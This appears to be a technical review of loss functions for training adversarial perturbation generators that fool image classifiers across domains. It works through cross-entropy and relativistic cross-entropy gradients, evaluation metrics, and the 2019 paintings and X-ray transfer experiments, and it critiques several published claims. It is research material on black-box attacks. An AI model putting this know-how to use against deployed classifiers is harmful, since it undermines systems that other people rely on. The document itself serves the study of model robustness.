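# Loss Functions for Training Adversarial Perturbation Generators That Transfer Across Image Domains

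## How a perturbation generator is trained, and what counts as a new domain

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. In image classification, the alteration is a small change to the pixel values, called a perturbation. A perturbation generator is a neural network that takes an image and returns a perturbed version of it. Researchers train the generator once, against a classifier they can inspect, and then run it on other images to try to fool other classifiers. They have presented successive methods largely as changes to the loss function, the number that training raises or lowers.

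### Adversarial examples that move between classifiers

Adversarial examples have been known since 2013. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a finding that soon followed, that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture. This is called transfer, and it makes black-box attacks possible. An attacker who cannot look inside the target classifier can make adversarial examples using a substitute, called the surrogate classifier, and send them to the target.

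A perturbation that fools the surrogate may not fool other models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a standard attack on 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the surrogate, a convolutional network called ResNet-50. The same images fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a vision transformer, 7.5% of the time. A cruder version of the attack succeeded less often on the surrogate (49.2%) but more often on VGG-16 (54.6%). So fitting a perturbation more tightly to the surrogate can make it less effective on other models, and success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer.

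Both of those attacks optimise each image separately, reusing nothing from earlier images. The stronger one starts from the clean image, computes how changing each pixel would affect the surrogate's loss, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats. Wang and colleagues used ten steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate.

A generator moves that computation into training. At attack time, it needs only one forward pass and no surrogate. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) measured 0.28 milliseconds per image for a trained generator, excluding training time, compared with several minutes for an earlier optimisation attack. However, a single set of weights has to work for every image. Poursaeed and colleagues saw their generator settle on simple patterns that change the prediction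 for most images, mixed with some features of the particular input.

### The training loop

Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the procedure as an algorithm, and most later work follows the same outline. The generator is an image-to-image network that shrinks the image, processes it and enlarges it again. The surrogate is an off-the-shelf classifier whose weights stay frozen throughout. One round of training goes like this:

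1. Draw a small batch of source images, x.
2. Run the generator on them. Its raw output, G(x), has no limit on how far it may stray from x.
3. Clip the output so that no pixel differs from the original by more than the perturbation budget, ε. Call the result x′.
4. Feed x′ to the frozen surrogate, along with x if the loss needs it.
5. Compute the loss from the surrogate's class scores or, for feature losses, from its intermediate activations.
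6. Send the gradient of the loss back through the surrogate and the clipping step into the generator, and update the generator's weights alone.

Training repeats these steps for each batch of images. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used batches of 16 and made one pass through the ImageNet training set, which contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Naseer and colleagues call the surrogate a "discriminator", a term from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator of realistic images trains against a second network that classifies images as real or fake. The analogy is loose because a GAN's discriminator learns alongside the generator, while the surrogate stays fixed and outputs class scores. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a real-or-fake term to their fooling loss, but it made the results worse.

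The clipping in step 3 is a short formula, applied to each pixel value separately:

x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε))

If a pixel has value 120 and the budget is 10, the permitted range is 110 to 130. When the generator outputs 147, the inner maximum of 147 and 110 is 147, and the outer minimum of 147 and 130 is 130. An output of 95 becomes 110, and an output of 124 is unchanged. A final clip keeps the result a legal pixel value, so a pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, even though the budget would allow 260.

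Clipping also affects what the generator learns. When the generator's proposed value for a pixel lies outside the band, changing that value slightly doesn't change x′, so the pixel contributes nothing to the update.

Poursaeed and colleagues enforce the budget differently. Their generator outputs the perturbation itself, f(x), which they multiply by min(1, ε/‖f(x)‖), where ‖f(x)‖ is the perturbation's largest entry. If the largest entry is 25 and the budget is 10, every entry shrinks to 0.4 of its value, so a change of 5 at another pixel becomes 2. Clipping would have cut the 25 to 10 and left the 5 unchanged. Rescaling therefore keeps the shape of the pattern, which clipping would distort by flattening its peaks. Because of this difference, a comparison between this method and later ones never tests the losses alone.

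### Cross-entropy as an attack objective

The oldest choice of loss is the one the classifier was trained to minimize, which the generator is instead trained to maximize. A classifier with C classes produces C raw scores called logits, one per class, which can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

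Suppose a toy classifier has three classes (bird, aeroplane and boat) and gives a clean photograph of a bird the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 58.32, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Cross-entropy, written H, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled class, which here is −ln 0.936, or 0.066. An attacker tries to raise this number, which the classifier was trained to lower. If a perturbation changes the logits to 1, 3 and 0, the probability of "bird" falls to 0.114, cross-entropy rises to 2.17, and the classifier predicts "aeroplane".

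Plain cross-entropy training, as Naseer and colleagues write it, seeks the generator weights that maximise H on the perturbed images. Their own proposal, relativistic cross-entropy, also uses the logits of the clean image. The label can be the surrogate's prediction for the clean image instead of a human annotation, so the generator can be trained on paintings or comics that nobody has sorted into ImageNet's classes.

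Poursaeed and colleagues used a modified form. Their generator minimises

−log H(k(x′), c)

where k(x′) is the surrogate's softmax output for the perturbed image and c is the correct class. They give an empirical reason for the logarithm: it worked well in their experiments. A little calculus suggests why it might. The derivative of H with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. Under plain cross-entropy, then, the downward push on the "bird" logit has strength 1 − p, which is 0.064 for the clean photograph above and 0.886 for the perturbed one. Nearly all the effort goes into an image that the generator has already won. Taking the logarithm divides each push by H, and the two strengths become 0.97 and 0.41. The weight moves back to the images that still resist. That is a reason to expect smoother training against the surrogate. Whether the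 perturbations then transfer any better is a separate matter, and the derivation is silent on it.

The second form in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* picks a destination. For each clean image it finds the class that the surrogate considers least likely, and the generator minimises

log H(k(x′), least likely class of x)

In the toy example that class is "boat", whose cross-entropy is 4.07 on the clean photograph. Training lowers this value by making "boat" more probable. This version needs no correct labels either. Poursaeed and colleagues found the two forms about equally good, but for the Inception network they got their best results from a third loss, which works directly on the logits. "GAP", the name used for the method in later papers, therefore covers several loss functions. Later summaries tend to simplify this. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) list GAP's loss as cross-entropy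 on the clean image, which must be a slip, because the generator cannot change that quantity.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer with universal perturbations, where the generator receives fixed noise as input and produces one pattern for all photographs. A pattern learned against VGG-16 changed that network's predictions on 93.9% of images, those of the similar VGG-19 on 89.6%, and those of ResNet-152, a deeper network of a different design, on 52.2%. A pattern learned against ResNet-152 changed VGG-16's predictions on 31.9%. Training against both VGG networks, which closely resemble each other, raised the result on ResNet-152 only slightly, to 54.1%. All of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet photographs, so only the architecture changed.

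### Two kinds of new domain

"Cross-domain" appears in many titles in this field and covers two different tests. One changes only the images, while the other also changes the dataset the target classifier was trained on, and therefore its set of classes.

An experiment by Naseer and colleagues shows the first, an image-only shift. They trained a generator on about 80,000 paintings, with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and then ran it on ImageNet photographs. With a plain cross-entropy loss, the perturbations changed the predictions of VGG-16 on 79.21% of the photographs and those of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on 66.45%. Although the generator was trained only on paintings, every gradient it received came through surrogate weights fitted to well over a million ImageNet photographs. Both target classifiers were trained on those same photographs, with the same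 1,000 classes.

A full domain shift removes that common ground. Zhang and colleagues define this setting strictly. The attacker has ImageNet and classifiers trained on it, but knows nothing about the target's training data or architecture and cannot query the target. Their seven target datasets range from CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes and 32×32-pixel images, to CUB-200-2011, which has 200 bird species and 448×448-pixel images.

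Nakka and Alahi report a result for plain cross-entropy in this setting. They trained the GAP generator themselves because no public copy existed, using ImageNet images and VGG-16 as the surrogate. With a perturbation budget of 10, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 bird classifier on CUB-200-2011 fell from 87.33% to 71.23%. Across nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, average accuracy fell from 90.81% to 69.78%. The exact figures deserve some caution because a retrained baseline never exactly matches the original, but most of these classifiers' accuracy survived the attack.

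Class scores are the most obvious obstacle. Cross-entropy trains the generator to lower the logit of one ImageNet class and let others rise. If the target is another ImageNet network, lowering a class score on the surrogate has a direct counterpart on the target. A bird classifier has no logit for "teapot" or "soccer ball", and it separates its classes by finer cues than most of ImageNet requires. The perturbation can therefore work only by damaging something that both networks compute before their class scores. Zhang and colleagues argue for feature losses along these lines, saying that a loss on the final layer may overfit to the source domain, while intermediate layers "presumably extract general features". At that point in their paper, this is a motivation taken from earlier work.

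The images also differ. Zhang and colleagues found that pixel values in ImageNet have about twice the standard deviation of those in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so a generator trained only on ImageNet receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Unfamiliar images also affect the surrogate. When they gave an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 a photograph from the bird dataset, some of its internal feature maps picked out the bird and others were badly off. In an image-only shift from paintings to photographs, the generator still receives unfamiliar images, but the surrogate and the target were built for the same kind of image.

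Naseer and colleagues also tested full domain shifts, from a chest X-ray classifier to ImageNet networks. A "cross-domain" figure from their paper can therefore come from either kind of test, so the surrogate's training dataset is worth checking before comparing the figure with others.

### Why fooling rate and accuracy after attack do not convert

The painting result above is a fooling rate and the bird result is an accuracy, and subtracting either from 100 does not make them comparable.

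Fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after perturbation, whether or not the first prediction was right. Accuracy after attack is the share of perturbed images that the classifier labels correctly. Poursaeed and colleagues define both and remark that they are highly correlated, since they assume a classifier that does well on clean images. For a classifier with no errors on clean images, the two would add up to exactly 100%. (*RobustBlack* (2024) gives the same relation between attack success rate and robust accuracy, with the same condition attached.)

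Real classifiers do make errors, and those images upset the sum. An image that had a wrong label and keeps it counts towards neither measure. An image that had a wrong label and becomes right by accident counts towards both. Every other image counts exactly once. Hence

fooling rate + accuracy after attack = 1 + (share accidentally corrected) − (share that keeps its wrong label)

The discrepancy is small for a strong attack and large for a weak one. Against VGG-16 at a budget of 10, Poursaeed and colleagues report a fooling rate of 80.8% and an accuracy of 17.7%, which sum to 98.5%. Naseer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to photographs at the same budget, and VGG-19 showed a fooling rate of 23.59% and an accuracy of 64.65%, which sum to 88.24%. This sum falls nearly 12 points short of 100% because weak noise leaves many of the model's original mistakes unchanged, and those images count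 toward neither figure. Attacks tend to be weak under full domain shift, so the shortcut causes the largest errors there.

The bird classifier's accuracy fell from 87.33% to 71.23%, so its fooling rate could be anywhere from 16.10% to 41.44%. The rate is 16.10% if the 12.67% of images it misclassified before the attack all kept their wrong labels. It is 41.44% if the perturbation corrected all of them, which is arithmetically possible but wildly implausible. Attack success rate, a third measure, has no single definition. Wang and colleagues count every perturbed image whose prediction differs from the true label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

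| Measure | What it counts | Bird classifier under plain cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | Perturbed images labelled correctly | 71.23% |
| Success rate, all images | Perturbed images labelled wrongly | 28.77% |
| Success rate, initially correct images | Correct predictions that the attack breaks | 18.4% to 32.9% |
| Fooling rate | Predictions that change | 16.1% to 41.4% |

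Only the first row is a reported result; the others are calculated from it and the clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues define "fooling rate" inconsistently, in one place as the share of images that the target misclassifies, and in another as the share of images that fool the target among those that fooled the surrogate.

Each measure also needs a reference point. For fooling rate, it is the rate that random noise achieves, which Naseer and colleagues found to be 23.59% at a budget of 10, 33.80% at 16 and 61.07% at 32. A 60% fooling rate is therefore far better than noise at a budget of 10 but no better at 32. For accuracy, the reference point is the clean score. A generator trained with plain cross-entropy reduced Nakka and Alahi's ResNet-50 bird classifier to 71.23% and their ResNet-50 car classifier to 69.15%. These scores are similar, but the car classifier started at 94.25% and lost 25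 points, while the bird classifier lost 16.

The metric reported depends on the kind of shift. Like Zhang and colleagues, Nakka and Alahi report fooling rates when the targets are ImageNet classifiers and accuracies when they are fine-grained classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. For plain cross-entropy, the average fooling rate is 59.2% over 16 convolutional ImageNet networks, and the average accuracy is 69.78% over the nine fine-grained classifiers. The attack is very probably weaker on the fine-grained classifiers, but the individual predictions are needed to determine by how much.

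## The relativistic cross-entropy loss and its gradients

Plain cross-entropy depends only on the surrogate's scores for the perturbed image. Naseer and colleagues argued that it does not directly enforce transfer, mainly because it leaves out the surrogate's scores for the clean image. Their relativistic cross-entropy subtracts the clean image's logits from those of the perturbed image and computes cross-entropy on the difference. The subtraction changes training considerably, though part of their explanation for it is wrong.

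### A loss borrowed from image generation

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed the idea for GANs. In a standard GAN, the discriminator gives each image a score C(x) for how real it looks, and a sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. The generator learns to raise that probability for its fakes. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that the probability for real images should fall at the same time. Half of every batch is fake, so a discriminator that rates the whole batch as real must be wrong about half of it. The relativistic discriminator scores a pair of images instead:

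sigmoid(C(real) − C(fake))

The relativistic discriminator estimates the probability that a real image is more realistic than a randomly drawn fake. The generator minimises −log sigmoid(C(fake) − C(real)), where C is the discriminator's score before the sigmoid, so the real image's score also affects how strongly the generator learns from the fake. In the experiments, this made training more stable and improved the generated images.

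Naseer and colleagues kept the subtraction but applied it to a single image before and after perturbation, with one logit per class for each version instead of a single score. A bigger difference is that their surrogate is frozen, whereas all of Jolicoeur-Martineau's arguments concern a discriminator that is still learning. Because neither the surrogate's weights nor the clean image changes, the clean logits enter the loss as constants, with a different set for each image. The attack therefore can't affect the surrogate's confidence on clean images, although Naseer and colleagues write that it also "forces the discriminator to maintain" high confidence on them.

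### The two losses and their gradients

Write a for the clean image's logits, a′ for the perturbed image's logits and y for the labelled class. The two losses are

CE = −log( exp(a′_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k) )

RCE = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k − a_k) )

where the sums run over all K classes. Call the fraction inside the first logarithm p′_y and the fraction inside the second r_y. The first is the surrogate's probability for the labelled class. The second is what the softmax function gives when its inputs are the changes in the logits, so it isn't the surrogate's probability for anything. It is proportional to p′_y / p_y, the perturbed probability divided by the clean one. (Naseer and colleagues first describe the surrogate's output as probabilities, but their derivation uses logits, and the results below hold only for logits.)

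To find the gradient, split the logarithm:

RCE = −(a′_y − a_y) + log Σ_k exp(a′_k − a_k)

The partial derivative of the loss with respect to a perturbed logit a′_i is the sum of the derivatives of its two terms. The first term contributes −1 if i is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(a′_i − a_i) / Σ_k exp(a′_k − a_k), which is r_i. The derivative is therefore r_y − 1 for the labelled class and r_i for every other class. Plain cross-entropy is the special case in which all the clean logits are equal, and its derivatives are p′_y − 1 and p′_i. Because the generator maximises the loss, both losses push the labelled class's logit down, with strength 1 − p′_y for plain cross-entropy and 1 − r_y for the relativistic loss, and push the other logits up by the same total amount.

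Suppose a three-class classifier gives a clean image the logits 8, 2 and 0, where the first class is correct. An untrained generator might leave these logits almost unchanged, and training might later move them to 3, 5 and 0.

| | Before perturbation: (8, 2, 0) | After perturbation: (3, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| p′_y | 0.997 | 0.119 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.003 | 2.13 |
| Push on the correct class, 1 − p′_y | 0.003 | 0.88 |
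| r_y | 0.333 | 0.0003 |
| Relativistic cross-entropy | 1.10 | 8.05 |
| Push on the correct class, 1 − r_y | 0.667 | 1.00 |

The relativistic loss's gradient is nearly 240 times as large as plain cross-entropy's at the start of the attack, but only 13% larger once the attack has succeeded. Almost all of its advantage therefore comes from images the surrogate classifies confidently, for which plain cross-entropy gives a very small gradient. Under the relativistic loss, an unperturbed image has a logit difference of zero for every class, so r_y is 1/K regardless of the surrogate's confidence.

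For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 1/K is 0.001, so the gradient on the labelled class's logit starts at a magnitude of 0.999 and can rise by at most 0.001. Naseer and colleagues describe the relativistic gradient as measuring the relative change in the prediction. That description fits the formula, but the gradient on the labelled class has a nearly constant magnitude close to 1. The clean logits affect an ImageNet attack mostly by determining which other classes it raises.

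### When the relativistic gradient is larger

The example is an instance of a general rule: r_y is below p′_y whenever y is the clean image's top class. To see this, divide the top and bottom of each fraction by its numerator:

p′_y = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(a′_k − a′_y))

r_y = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(a′_k − a′_y) · exp(a_y − a_k))

Both sums now run over the classes other than y. The second contains the same terms as the first, each multiplied by exp(a_y − a_k). If y has the highest clean logit, then a_y − a_k is positive for every other class k, so every multiplier is greater than 1 and the second sum is larger. This makes r_y smaller and the push 1 − r_y stronger, whatever the values of the perturbed logits.

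The paper's proof sketch for this conclusion doesn't work. It requires the sum of exp(a′_k − a_k) over the other classes to exceed the sum of exp(a′_k), but for the unperturbed image above, the two sums are 2 and 8.39. The comparison also depends on the logits' zero point, so adding the same number to every clean logit changes it without changing either loss. A valid proof would have to depend only on differences between logits.

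Naseer and colleagues also claim that the relativistic gradient stays stronger when the surrogate misclassifies the clean image, reasoning that plain cross-entropy gives a weaker update because the attacker's goal is already achieved. This reasoning is wrong because the plain cross-entropy gradient on the correct class's logit has magnitude 1 − p′_y, which is largest when the surrogate gives that class a low probability. For example, with two classes, clean logits of 0 and 5, and the first class correct, this magnitude starts at 0.99 for plain cross-entropy and 0.5 for the relativistic loss.

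How much misclassified images weaken the claim depends on the number of classes, K. Before any perturbation, the relativistic push is stronger than the cross-entropy push exactly when the surrogate gives the labelled class a probability above 1/K. On ImageNet, where K is 1000, the labelled class often exceeds this threshold even when the photograph is misclassified. When it doesn't, the cross-entropy push is larger by at most 0.001, because the relativistic push is already 0.999. With fewer classes, 1/K is larger, so the claim can fail more often and by a wider margin. If the attacker uses the surrogate's own clean predictions as labels, which the method allows, the labelled class is always the top class and the proof covers every image.

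### Whether larger gradients can explain transfer

In the NeurIPS 2019 reviews published with the paper, the first reviewer asked how and why an idea from image generation applied to attacks, and what kinds of features transferred between domains. The second accepted that the experiments supported the loss, but complained that the paper did not explain "the fundamental reason why this loss has a benefit".

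Naseer and colleagues responded with the gradient analysis, which became a section of the published paper, and with further comparisons of the two losses. In one, they split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes, trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each, and tested whether attacks transferred to classes the other network had not been trained on. The relativistic loss also did better in this test. They argued that it produces larger gradients, which make training more efficient and adversarial examples stronger.

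That answer is hard to reconcile with its own evidence. Naseer and colleagues measured the larger gradients on 100 random images with VGG-16, while running MI-FGSM, an iterative attack on single images. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) gives its update rule. Each step divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, adds the result to a running total, and then moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of that total. A gradient 240 times as large produces exactly the same step, so any gain under such an attack has to come from the gradient's direction, except where rounding has reduced a tiny gradient to zero.

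The two losses' gradients differ in direction. For the unperturbed image with logits 8, 2 and 0, plain cross-entropy puts 88% of its upward push on the second class, the runner-up. The relativistic loss splits its upward push equally between the two wrong classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested an attack loss that keeps this even split throughout. They call it relative cross-entropy (RCE), and both the name and the abbreviation are easily confused with the relativistic loss. RCE is the cross-entropy for the correct class minus the average cross-entropy over all K classes. The log-sum-exp terms cancel, leaving the average logit minus the correct class's logit. For every image, the derivative is 1/K − 1 for the correct class and 1/K for each other class. These are the relativistic loss's derivatives before any perturbation.

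The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Both losses fooled the surrogate every time, but the even split pushed the correct class to an average rank of 1,000th out of 1,000, compared with 753rd for plain cross-entropy. On a VGG-16 target, the even split moved the average rank from 41st to 81st but raised the success rate only from 76.4% to 78.5%. Across the five target networks, the gain in success rate ranged from 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Pushing away from the correct class in all directions lowers its rank further but doesn't change the top prediction much more often.

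The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate of Naseer and colleagues' generators by roughly seven to nine points when they trained on paintings. The two comparisons differ in budget, surrogate and images, so the gap between them proves little. Still, it is a reason to look for an effect that can occur when one network learns from many images but not when an attack optimises each image alone.

Overall gradient size is also an unlikely explanation here, because Naseer and colleagues trained their generators with Adam. This optimiser divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of the running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient became 240 times as large, the numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor and the step would hardly change. But Adam cannot even out differences between images in the same batch, because it uses only their combined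 gradient.

Suppose the generator has already moved one image in a batch of 16 to (3, 5, 0), while the other 15 are still at (8, 2, 0). Under plain cross-entropy, the push on the correct class is 0.88 for the fooled image and 0.04 for the other 15 combined. Under the relativistic loss, it is 1 for the fooled image and 10 for the others combined. The weighting between images may therefore matter more than the size of the gradients. This inference comes from the formulas, not from experiments, and it ignores how each push changes as it propagates back through the surrogate. The logarithm that Poursaeed and colleagues put around cross-entropy corrects the same imbalance.

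One could test this idea by rescaling plain cross-entropy so that every image carries equal weight, keeping the direction of each image's gradient the same, and measuring how much of the relativistic loss's gain this reproduces. The comparison in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* can't separate the effect of image weighting from that of gradient direction, because switching losses changes both.

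Naseer and colleagues also suggest that the generator learns a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the underlying distribution of images. The formula partly supports this for the source data, because relativistic cross-entropy depends only on how far a perturbation shifts the logits. A photograph that the surrogate classifies with near certainty and a painting that it classifies with little confidence both start with a loss of log K and a logit gradient of the same size. With plain cross-entropy, the paintings with low-confidence classifications would dominate the early updates. It is therefore reasonable to expect the relativistic loss to make training less sensitive to the choice of source images.

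The same property might affect which classes the perturbed images are assigned to. The upward push on a wrong class's logit depends on how far that logit has risen from its value on the clean image, so classes that the clean image already resembled get no advantage. A generator whose pattern tends to raise one class's logit would be pushed to raise it on every image. The first NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the adversarial examples shown in the paper all had the same predicted label, "jigsaw puzzle", and asked whether paintings were biased towards it. The shared label fits this argument but supports it only weakly, because a generator trained with plain cross-entropy might also settle on a single class.

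The derivation involves only the surrogate, not the target classifier, and the loss function contains no information about which features the two networks share.

### The targeted version

For a targeted attack, where the classifier must output a chosen class y′, Naseer and colleagues give a different formula. The generator minimises

CE(a′, y′) + CE(a, y)

The first term falls as the perturbed image moves towards the chosen class. The second is the cross-entropy of the clean image for its own class. Its derivative with respect to every generator weight is zero, because the clean image comes from the source data and the surrogate is frozen. For the image with logits 8, 2 and 0, this term adds 0.003 to the loss throughout training. As written, the targeted loss therefore trains the generator exactly as plain cross-entropy towards y′ would.

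Jolicoeur-Martineau had made the same point about ordinary GANs, where researchers usually leave the real-image term out of the generator's loss because its gradient is zero. In the relativistic GAN, the real image's score affects the generator's gradient because it is inside the same sigmoid as the fake image's score. The targeted formula puts the clean logits in a separate term, so they don't affect the generator's gradient. The printed algorithm also mistakenly updates the generator to maximise the loss in both versions, which with the targeted formula would train it away from the chosen class.

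A targeted loss that did subtract the clean logits would probably work worse. Suppose the target is the third class of the same image, and the perturbation has raised that class's logit from 0 to 4. The logits are now 8, 2 and 4, so the classifier still outputs the first class by a wide margin. Plain cross-entropy still pushes the target class up with a strength of 0.98. But the differences from the clean logits are 0, 0 and 4, so r for the target class is already 0.965 and the relativistic push has dropped to 0.035. Training on this image would almost stop well before the attack succeeded. In an untargeted attack the push grows as the attack advances, but here it fades as the target class's logit rises, whether or not that logit has become the highest. Reversing the earlier proof also shows that the relativistic push is always weaker than the plain one when the target is the clean image's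 lowest-scoring class.

Other changes to the gradient can help targeted attacks. The even-split loss of Zhang, Benz and colleagues raises the target class's logit at a constant rate and lowers all the others equally. In their strongest single-surrogate attack, on individual ImageNet images, it raised targeted success on VGG-16 from 26.5% with plain cross-entropy to 59.8%. The attack discarded the gradient's size, so the gain comes entirely from its direction, which evidently matters much more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

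The instructions in Naseer and colleagues' *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"* (2019) give one training command, which sets the surrogate model, the training images and the perturbation budget, and trains with the relativistic loss. They describe no option for choosing a target class, so how the targeted version was meant to work remains unclear.

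## From paintings and chest X-rays to photographs: the 2019 experiments

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* tests how much the relativistic loss helps a generator in experiments that vary the source images, the surrogate and the perturbation budget. All the experiments target ImageNet classifiers and use ImageNet photographs as test images.

Naseer and colleagues used four sets of source images: about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic-book images, 10,000 chest X-rays and ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. Their surrogates were four ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) and one chest X-ray classifier. Perturbation budgets ranged from 7 to 32. Most results come from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, but some comparisons with other attacks use sets of 5,000 and 1,000.

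### One controlled test of the loss

Naseer and colleagues report only one experiment in which they trained generators with both losses. It used paintings as the source images and ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives fooling rates in percent.

| Loss | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | SqueezeNet | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 79.21 | 78.96 | 69.32 | 66.45 |
| Relativistic cross-entropy | 86.95 | 85.88 | 77.81 | 75.21 |
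| Gain in points | 7.74 | 6.92 | 8.49 | 8.76 |

The budget was almost certainly 10, because the relativistic figures for the two VGG networks also appear in the results for that budget. The gain is sizable. On VGG-16, the share of photographs that keep their original prediction drops by more than a third, from 20.79% to 13.05%.

With 50,000 test photographs, the choice of images can account for only a few tenths of a point. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, because two generators trained with the same loss from different random starting weights would also differ somewhat, and Naseer and colleagues report one figure per cell, with no repeated runs. The agreement across all four targets is limited evidence against chance, since the four columns presumably come from the same pair of generators.

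The test also covers only one source set and one surrogate. Changing the source images had about as large an effect as changing the loss. When Naseer and colleagues kept ResNet-152 and the relativistic loss but trained on ImageNet photographs instead of paintings, the fooling rate rose by 8.45 points to 95.40% on VGG-16 and by 7.38 points to 93.26% on VGG-19. They report no plain cross-entropy result for ImageNet. The loss could matter more there, because a surrogate is usually more confident on photographs and this weakens plain cross-entropy's early gradients, or less, because a generator that already does well has less room to improve.

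### Classes the surrogate never learned

The test on two disjoint halves of ImageNet's classes did not involve a generator, although it looks closer to a full domain shift. Naseer and colleagues compared the losses there using MI-FGSM, FGSM and DIM, which all compute a new perturbation for each image. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) describes FGSM and DIM. FGSM takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient.

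With all three attacks, the relativistic loss reduced the classifiers' accuracy more than plain cross-entropy did. FGSM, like MI-FGSM, ignores the gradient's overall size, so apart from rounding effects, its gain must come from the relativistic loss pushing the wrong classes up evenly on a clean image. A generator could also benefit from the more even weighting of images, but this experiment does not test that.

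In the same three attacks on networks trained on all of ImageNet, the relativistic loss also lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring. It moved the logits further from their clean values too, but this is weaker evidence because the loss is defined on that change.

### Where the figure of 99% comes from

According to the abstract, a generator trained on "Paintings, Cartoons or Medical images" can fool ImageNet classifiers at rates of up to about 99%, at a budget of 10. These are some of the fooling rates at that budget, all with the relativistic loss:

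| Surrogate | Source images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Paintings | 99.58 (surrogate) | 98.97 | 47.90 |
| VGG-16 | Comics | 99.83 (surrogate) | 99.56 | 58.18 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.75 (surrogate) | 99.44 | 52.64 |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 86.95 | 85.88 | 98.03 (surrogate) |
| ResNet-152 | Comics | 88.94 | 88.84 | 94.18 (surrogate) |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 95.40 | 93.26 | 99.02 (surrogate) |

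At this budget, the figures near 99% come from attacks on the surrogate or a closely related model. The surrogate was an ImageNet classifier in every case, so only the training images came from a different domain. The generator that fooled VGG-19 on 98.97% of photographs fooled ResNet-152 on 47.90%. The claim is misleading for medical images, because the highest fooling rate that Naseer and colleagues report for an X-ray generator at a budget of 10 is 40.81%.

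High success rates do extend to other architectures at a perturbation budget of 16. A generator trained on paintings against Inception-v3 succeeded against Inception-v4 on 99.7% of 1,000 photographs and against a 152-layer ResNet on 98.9%. Wang and colleagues later benchmarked generator attacks and found this method to be one of the two strongest against standard convolutional networks.

Transfer depends heavily on the surrogate network. Generators trained against ResNet-152 did well on the VGG networks, while those trained against the VGG networks did poorly on ResNet-152. An older attack, UAP, optimises one fixed pattern on ImageNet photographs and adds it to every image. Its VGG-16 pattern fooled ResNet-152 63.40% of the time, more than any of the three VGG-16 generators in the table. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, UAP reached 58.00% and the generators between 40.98% and 53.02%. These results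 contradict Naseer and colleagues' claim that their attack is much stronger than earlier universal methods in both white-box and black-box tests. The controlled test of the loss used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, which made transfer easier.

They also compared their method with GAP, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. When the target was the surrogate itself and the budget was 10, GAP fooled VGG-16 on 80.80% of photographs and Inception-v3 on 98.3%. The relativistic generators trained on paintings reached 99.58% and 99.65%. These results don't measure transfer between classifiers. The two methods also enforce the budget differently, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement.

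### A surrogate trained on chest X-rays

For a stricter test, Naseer and colleagues replaced the ImageNet surrogate with CheXNet, which Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, built to detect pneumonia. It is a DenseNet-121 trained on a collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. The generators trained against it on X-rays, paintings or comics, then attacked ImageNet classifiers. At a budget of 10, the fooling rates were as follows:

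| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.59 | 18.06 | 17.05 |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81 | 22.00 | 20.53 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12 | 31.52 | 29.00 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47 | 33.69 | 31.81 |

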